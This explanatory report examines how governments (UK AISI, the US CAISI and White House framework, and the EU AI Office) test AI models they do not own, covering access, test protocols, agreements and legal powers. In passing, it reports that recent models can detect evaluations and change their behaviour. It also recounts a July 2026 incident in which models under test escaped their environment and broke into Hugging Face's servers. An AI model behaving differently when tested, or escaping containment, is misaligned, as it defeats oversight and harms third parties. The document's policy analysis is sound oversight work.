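# Who controls the tests when governments evaluate AI models they do not own

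## What a government test of a company's model consists of

Governments in several countries test advanced AI models that private companies (developers) have built and own. A public body, called the government evaluator, gets access to a model, often before the developer releases it (pre-deployment testing). The evaluator gives the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, such as breaking into a computer network or advising on a chemical weapon. It then reports to its own government and to the developer. The model usually stays on the developer's computers throughout.

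Developers run such tests themselves. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives two reasons for the government to test models too. The first is that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said governments should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework", Rappler reported. The second is that some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. For example, a tester can't judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work without knowing what works. The first reason would justify testing by any independent body, such as a university, while the second requires a government but applies to fewer tests.

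### The three public bodies

Government testing took shape at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. On 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta announced that they would collaborate on testing the next generation of models. A UK government press release presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to the companies. The agreed wording, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more guarded. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests before and after release. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen, for models "developed within their countries" and under local law. No company committed in it to hand over any particular model. The reference to where models are developed mattered because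 most of the companies present were American, although the statement left intact the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is used. China had signed the summit's general declaration a day earlier but did not join the testing agreement.

Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, built from an existing taskforce. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By April 2026, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's written answer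 to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The United States created its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as the summit, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. FedScoop judged that its main role stayed much the same. The center was renamed again after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were not yet following the order. The center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards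 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name, but a news item there about the assessment of a Chinese model still uses CAISI.

That page also lists CAISI's duties, which include leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, serving as the industry's main contact in government, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties give CAISI its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White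 House* (2026) had relayed a report of plans to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. The office applies the AI Act, the Union's AI law, to general-purpose models, so it can make legal demands of developers. UK AISI and CAISI work through voluntary agreements, under which developers give access without being legally required to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, accordingly classes the European law as comprehensive regulation and UK AISI as pre-deployment evaluation.

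### One test, from request to report

The UK AI Security Institute described how it tests models in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after roughly its first year. Practice has probably changed since, but the stages it describes are a fair guide to what any such test involves.

A government test begins with the choice of a system. UK AISI looked for models likely to match or beat the best then available, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide. The evaluator then has to agree with the developer on which version of the model to test. A company preparing a release has many versions, saved at different points in training and with different protections, and a result strictly applies only to the version tested. Because the final version may be ready only days before launch, UK AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models,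 which are earlier versions similar to the one the public would get. It said that how similar a proxy needs to be was an open scientific question.

The two sides then agree on terms, which may include a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids whoever receives confidential information from passing it on. UK AISI also takes its own precautions. It gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a separate code name, and it restricts material to listed staff who need to see it.

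Before the model arrives, the evaluator writes down how it will run the test, which UK AISI calls preregistration. Staff document the tasks, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim the report may make, and senior researchers review the plan and a draft report without results. They do this early mainly because the launch date may be close, leaving little chance to fix a badly designed test once access opens. Writing claims down beforehand also makes them harder for anyone to soften later.

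The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. The narrowest form is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a paying customer would. Safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, can hide what the model knows from a tester who has only this access. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it knows how, and someone might later find a way round the refusal. UK AISI therefore also asks for a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself, would be deeper still. American developers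 "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reported more than 40 completed evaluations.

Once evaluators have access, they start on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. They reword prompts, adjust settings such as how much randomness the model uses in its answers, and build software around the model, called a scaffold, which might let it search the internet, handle files or try again after an error. In one common exercise, testers give a model tools and ask it to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a target computer system. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Testers can also overstate its ability by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps separate sets for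 tuning and for testing. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, which may make testing harder still.

UK AISI planned three tiers of testing, with the depth depending on the results. The first tier is automated tests, which cover many subjects with low confidence and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these show a worrying rise in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks trying by hand to draw out the model's abilities and devising new attacks on its safeguards. If the rise is large, outside specialists work for several weeks, sometimes with a study of whether people perform a task better with the model than with an internet search. A developer that allows only a week of testing in effect limits the institute to the first tier. The institute described these tiers as an ideal it had yet to reach, and it did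 not know how often the quick tests would miss something that slower ones would catch.

Capture-the-flag tasks can be scored automatically, by checking whether the model found the flag. For open questions, experts list what a good answer must contain, and a human or a second language model marks the answers against that list. UK AISI checks the language model's marks against those of human experts. Evaluators then compare the scores with a baseline, such as the performance of novices, specialists or earlier models. Choosing the baseline takes a good deal of judgement, because the same score can look alarming next to a novice's and unremarkable next to that of last year's model.

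Finally, the evaluator reports to the developer, before release if possible. It does not pass or fail the model, and the company still decides whether to release it. UK AISI thought the science too young for its results to certify a model as safe. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only appeal to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The public may see little of this. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or security-related material.

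### The decisions that make up a test protocol

The choices made at all the stages above form the test protocol. The same party does not have to make every choice. Four parties could be involved: the developer, the evaluator, the evaluator's own government, and another government, usually that of the country where the developer is based. The table lists the ways each could exercise control, though few tests would involve all of them.

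| Decision | Developer | Government evaluator | Evaluator's own government | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the test happens | Offers or withholds the model | Chooses which systems to ask for | Passes a law that compels access, or declines to | Presses or orders a developer on its territory to refuse |
| Which model | Supplies an early, proxy or final version | Asks for the version closest to release | Sets priorities, such as testing foreign models | Approves some models for foreign testers and not others |
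| What access | Grants black-box, helpful-only or deeper access | States what its methods need | Provides secure or classified facilities | Restricts what may leave the country |
| How long | Sets the release date and the day access opens | Chooses between quick and slow tests | Fixes a minimum period in law | Holds up approval, which shortens the window |
| With what budget | Sets limits on use of the model, or charges for it | Divides staff and computing among tests | Funds the evaluator | Shares staff or costs in a joint test |
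| Which tasks | Proposes or objects to subjects | Writes the tasks | Names the risks that matter and supplies secret knowledge | Contributes tasks to a joint test |
| Who sees the data | Records inputs and outputs, or promises not to | Limits access among its own staff | Brings in other agencies | Receives results under a sharing arrangement |
| Who interprets the results | Applies its own safety thresholds and decides on release | Scores answers, picks baselines and drafts findings | Judges what the findings mean for national security | Draws its own conclusions from shared results |
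| Who publishes | Issues its own summary, or asks for cuts | Issues a report | Clears or blocks the report | Objects to the release of material it supplied |

Restrictions can come from the evaluator's government as well as from the developer. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why, and the Associated Press account of this concerns how the government handled its own center. But having many entries in the government's column does not mean that it is interfering. CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across government take part and allow testing in classified settings, which is hard to object to if secret knowledge is the reason for having a state evaluator.

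### Control by contract and control through possession

A party can control one of these decisions because an agreement says so, or because it physically has what the decision is about. The difference matters when the two sides are in dispute.

The developer normally keeps the model on computers it runs, and the evaluator sends prompts to them and receives the answers. The developer can therefore delay access, slow it down or switch it off, even if no contract gives it the right to. An agreement can limit this with promises about dates, versions or volumes of use. But the evaluator must then notice a breach, and with only black-box access it may struggle to tell which version is answering. A promise not to log the tests, which UK AISI regards as important for protecting their integrity, is also hard to check because any logging would happen on the developer's machines.

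The evaluator has some control because it holds its tasks until it sends them and its findings after the test. A developer that wants to review a report before publication, or to keep part of it confidential, therefore needs a contract, a law or the evaluator's goodwill. So non-disclosure terms matter much more at the end of a test than at the start, when the developer can protect itself by withholding information.

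An alternative is American car safety testing, in which federal testers put dummies in cars, run the cars into walls and publish the data, according to the Associated Press. The closest equivalent in AI is testing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Once such a model is released, an evaluator with enough computing power can choose the hours, tools and depth of the test without the developer's permission.

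For closed models, only legislation could give an evaluator comparable access before release, and Britain has no such law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get the two companies' newest models. In October, the Cabinet Office announced that evaluations of the latest generation were under way and said they followed work with developers "and the US Government". In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the British framework.

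## What the American and British agreements commit companies to

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a developer to hand over a model, so a company's obligations to them depend on what it has agreed to. The public knows about the American testing agreements only through press announcements. Britain has published the full text of memoranda with companies, but they contain very little about testing.

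### The agreements with CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The two sides would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

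The announced wording says that access should begin before release, which is probably the most useful thing an evaluator could ask for, but it leaves almost all of the test protocol open. NIST did not announce who decides whether a model is "major", which version the company supplies, how many days the institute gets or who may publish the results. Under that wording alone, a company could hand over a model with all its safeguards on, two days before launch, and still keep its promise. The memoranda themselves may be stricter. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), told Congress that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or cover every company at the frontier.

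NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, but the arrangement with the companies continued. In May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST added that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships, presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which clauses changed.

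NIST's stated aims changed. In 2024 it wrote mainly about safety risks and how to mitigate them. In 2026 it wrote about national security and also wanted the government to understand "the state of international AI competition". It expected the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a developer has no duty to fix a weakness that CAISI finds.

Companies have given more than the announced terms seem to require. Some of the models CAISI had evaluated by May 2026 were still unreleased. NIST says developers "frequently" reduced safeguards for CAISI's tests, which implies that they sometimes did not. Specialists from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security.

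NIST also said that the agreements are flexible enough to accommodate rapid advances in AI. That might let CAISI ask for a new kind of access without renegotiating, or it might let a developer narrow the access it gives. Only the text would show which, and NIST does not appear to have published it.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a month after the new CAISI agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It orders officials to create a second way for models to enter government testing. The order concerns one kind of risk, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough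 to count as "covered frontier models".

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with the main developers, but it did not lead the design. The three agencies only had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

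Under section 3(b) of the order, the framework would let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners would get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

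The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would comply. Even the full 30 days would leave little room for the weeks of specialist work that UK AISI plans for when a result is worrying. The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if the review is too short to identify risks, the criteria are narrow, or developers decline to take part. The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. A problem that the government found late could still delay the public launch, but outside organisations might already be using the model by then.

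The order attaches conditions to the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, disclosure and use of the model. These mostly protect the developer. The condition on use may matter more than it first appears, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is valuable to an intelligence agency, whatever the agency concludes about its safety. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer therefore has good reason to want a written promise that officials will use a submitted model only for testing. But the order calls only for "appropriate" requirements and leaves their content to the framework.

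Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing them. An agency therefore could not use this section to make testing compulsory. But the limit is narrow, because the order expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, including export control.

The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials leaked a developer's secrets during a review, the company would have to sue under a contract or another law, so the wording of the framework matters to companies as well as to the public.

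### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits. Consulting them made sense because officials could hardly design a workable test of a company's model without learning how the company builds and launches it, but these companies also have the most to gain from light terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying that the administration was talking to "many more" companies, though only these three are known to have commented on the draft.

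In their comments, the companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House accepted, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which relayed reporting by Politico. In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Developers do this often, and if each trial counted as a release, they might have to wait up to 30 days before every one. But the concession could leave a gap in evaluation, because a trial may give real users a version that no official has seen. The size of the gap would depend on how the framework defines a trial and how many people a trial may include, neither of which is public.

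On 4 August, White House officials went through the framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources who attended or heard about these meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

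Axios also reported that models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees" would have limited access, but it did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, it would be the heaviest demand in the framework, because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work and would have to limit that use for a month. It would also cover a gap in earlier proposals, which tended to overlook what companies do with models before release. But the insider-risk conditions in the executive order apply to the government's access, so the limit might instead be on government employees, to protect the developer from careless or dishonest officials.

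Open models are exempt from the White House vetting plan. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy. As Nolan pointed out, the plan therefore leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington. This probably matters little, because a Chinese developer would be unlikely to volunteer a model to the NSA, and American officials can download it once it is released. The exemption matters more for American open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them if a problem turns up after release. Officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

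Some developers of open models saw the exemption as a disadvantage. They told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Accounts differ on whether the companies at the meeting made a commitment. Nolan wrote that they agreed to the proposed arrangement. Campus Technology reported that the White House had announced no agreement and that no participant had publicly described one. It is therefore unclear which developers have signed up, or whether a formal agreement exists.

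### The dispute over publishing the framework

According to Semafor, the White House told the companies at the meeting that it would not publish the framework, and did not answer when Semafor asked why. An unnamed official had already told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The order classifies the benchmark, and there is a good case for that. Campus Technology noted that detailed tests of hacking ability could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. This reason does not apply to how long a review lasts, what a developer must supply, who chooses the trusted partners or what happens when a company disagrees with a finding. Britain's memoranda and the European Union's AI Act are public, and publishing them does not seem to have helped anyone attack a computer network.

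The secrecy could also reduce participation in the scheme, which is voluntary. Companies told Semafor they worried that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Critics with different views of AI regulation objected. Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They offered to receive sensitive details in a classified annex, which would have answered the argument about hacking tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit organisation that wants enforceable rules for AI, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of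 the R Street Institute, who feared a more burdensome regime than Biden's, called it "de facto licensing". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation concerned with the rule of law, has made the most persistent attempt to get the text. It requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out can't know why they were left out. As a practical example, it cites an incident in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing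 internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but the evaluators could not find out whether the government's review would test for that kind of failure.

The lawsuit has produced very little information. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

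The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes that list, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Seven pages is short for a document meant to settle confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the conduct of the review, so separate agreements with each developer may have to supply much of the detail.

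The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages: one for classified information, one for information that a different law protects, and one for privileged material and internal deliberations. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless part of the document was classified all along or officials have classified it since. The third is also questionable, because officials had already discussed the framework with outside companies. A court may have to decide whether the exemptions apply.

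### Britain's memoranda

The American text also matters to other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could override any promise a company has made to Britain.

Britain has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Testing is a small part of these broad partnership documents. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) is mostly about economic growth, the use of AI in public services and new computing infrastructure. OpenAI and the government agree to improve their understanding of AI capabilities and security risks. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, with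 a new programme for sharing technical information and possible research on safety and safeguards. OpenAI does not promise access to any model, before or after release. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

Google DeepMind went further five months later. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more technical information about what its models can do, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, so until about the end of 2028.

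The memorandum does not specify whether "priority technical access" comes before release, how long it lasts, whom UK AISI has priority over or whether "technical" means anything deeper than black-box access. It also gives British scientists "priority access" to DeepMind's scientific tools, which suggests that "priority" is a general promise of favourable treatment. The memorandum is not legally binding, so the government could not go to court if DeepMind supplied a model late or not at all.

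Both memoranda allow for separate binding agreements. UK AISI mentions non-disclosure agreements in its account of its work, so the enforceable duties may be in those agreements, and some would bind the institute rather than the company. Neither government appears to have published an operational testing agreement with a developer. NIST has published a template contract for its AI consortium, but it was written for joint research by many member organisations, so it can't show what a developer accepted when it gave CAISI an unreleased model.

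The table compares what is publicly known about the terms of a test in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Is the text public? | Access before release | Length of access | Who may publish results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI (2024) | No, only an announcement | Yes, for "major new models" | Not announced | Not announced |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | No, only an announcement | Yes | Not announced | Not announced |
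| White House framework (August 2026) | No, only press reports and the order behind it | Yes, for closed models that qualify | Up to 30 days | Not known |
| UK memorandum with OpenAI (2025) | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind (2025) | Yes | "Priority technical access", with no timing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The text of the agreements that clearly provide for access before release is secret. The British memoranda are public in full, but their promises are too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken them.

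### Whether Britain should make access a legal duty

The obvious remedy is a law requiring companies to give UK AISI access to their models. In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said in the King's Speech, which outlines planned legislation, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later Britain still had no law requiring access, and ministers relied on companies' cooperation.

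The main argument for a legal duty to cooperate is that a company may cooperate voluntarily while it is on good terms with the government and has time before a launch, but stop when a competitor is about to release something better. Companies that cooperate also take on a burden that others avoid. A law could require the same of every company. It could also set a minimum period of access, which none of the published documents does.

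A duty that covered only access to the model would leave out other things evaluators need from a developer. They may need a helpful-only version, advice on how to get the best performance from it, and engineers who answer questions quickly. A compelled company could supply only what the law specified, so Parliament would have to write these things into the duty or let UK AISI specify them. Rules about technical access would also need frequent revision as models change.

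A British law requiring testing would also have limited reach. Google LLC, whose address is in Mountain View, California, signed DeepMind's memorandum, even though DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, and the market is large enough that most developers would probably comply. But a developer could respond by launching in Britain later than elsewhere, and then UK AISI would not have tested the model before its first release. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model, as it reportedly did in September 2026, a British law would leave the company facing conflicting demands from the two governments. I think a statutory duty would still improve on the present arrangement, but mainly with companies that are reluctant for commercial reasons.

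### What a developer loses by refusing

In the United States, a developer that declines a test breaks no federal law, and the executive order gives no official the power to punish it, but it would lose some direct benefits. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to get closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies, and a company outside the framework would have no part in choosing the trusted partners who receive its model first. Taking part also has drawbacks, because officials may ask detailed questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break it. Government systems that hold such details for several companies would also be an attractive target for hackers.

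The larger pressure on companies to participate comes from outside the agreements. Campus Technology pointed to the government's influence as a customer, a funder of research and an enforcer of export controls. If agencies came to expect their suppliers to participate, the leading developers might have little commercial choice but to do so. The administration has not confirmed any such condition for suppliers.

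The American government has shown that it can restrict access to a model without the company's agreement. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The government had never used that authority to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a group of undisclosed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners that officials had vetted. Protect Democracy is suing the government and has an interest in making its actions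 look arbitrary, but the Congressional Research Service also reported that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend a model.

These accounts do not link the directive to a refusal to allow testing. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement, so signing one does not protect a developer from this kind of order. Still, any company deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows that the same government can take its products off the market within hours, which makes it hard to tell how voluntary a later agreement is.

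Some members of Congress would prefer open legal requirements. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, and argued that this oversight belongs where people can see and question it. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation before deployment for certain models. A legal duty would take away a developer's freedom to refuse, but the developer could also know in advance what officials may ask for and what happens if it refuses.

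A developer that refuses UK AISI risks much less. DeepMind's memorandum provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government contracts, which gives up one of the few ways Britain could press it to cooperate. If it refused, the company would lose the institute's findings about its model, and perhaps some goodwill from a government that is also discussing data centres and public-sector work with it.

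## What European law lets regulators demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to let it test a model. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

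These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explained. Developers replace their models so often that this delay probably matters little for the most advanced ones.

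The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks the amendments, shows none in the articles on information requests, evaluations and fines. The Omnibus notes that the Commission alone is responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A developer therefore deals with one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, rather than 27 national ones.

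### Requests for information

The AI Office would normally start with documents. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission demand the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. These can include the results of the developer's own tests. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also ask it to request information.

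Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes.

### Evaluations

The AI Office can also test a model itself. *Article 92* (European Commission edition) allows this on either of two grounds. The first is to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, when its answers to an information request were insufficient. The second is to investigate EU-level risks from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel. This second ground doesn't require an information request first. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but it doesn't need the board's consent or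 the developer's.

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access through an API, the interface that software uses to send a model inputs and receive its outputs, or by other technical means, "including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that host it and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

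The regulation also covers ways a developer could hamper a test without refusing it. The Commission's decision sets the date by which access must start and can set minimum speeds for the model's responses. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. UK AISI can only ask companies to promise this, but the Commission would find compliance just as hard to check.

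The regulation leaves parts of the test protocol open. It does not mention helpful-only models. The Commission could probably demand one that the developer's staff already use, but it is less clear that it could make a company train one. The regulation also doesn't specify who pays for the computing or set a minimum or maximum length for an evaluation. It gives the developer no formal role in deciding the tasks or scoring.

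The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out any of these evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. In judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could shrink the pool of candidates, because many people who have tested unreleased models did so by working with the companies that built them.

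### Confidentiality

A developer's strongest objection to such deep access is that its secrets might leak. *Article 78* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts must accept the same duties, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before it appoints them.

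The "strictly necessary" rule also gives a developer grounds to resist a broad demand. If testers could answer their question through an API, the developer could argue that they don't need the model's weights. The rule would help less against a request for a helpful-only model, because API access to the ordinary version is no substitute.

The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with it. It could therefore pass findings to a body such as UK AISI if that body counts as a regulatory authority, but UK AISI says it is not one. Article 78 does not require the Commission to get the developer's consent before sharing.

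### Fines and appeals

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a developer for failing to give access for an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

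A fine may come too late to help an evaluator who needs access this week, because the Commission must first set out its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. A developer competing closely with a rival might also risk a fine to launch earlier. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it sets no rate for them.

The Commission also has stronger powers. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another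 public interest that the Act protects.

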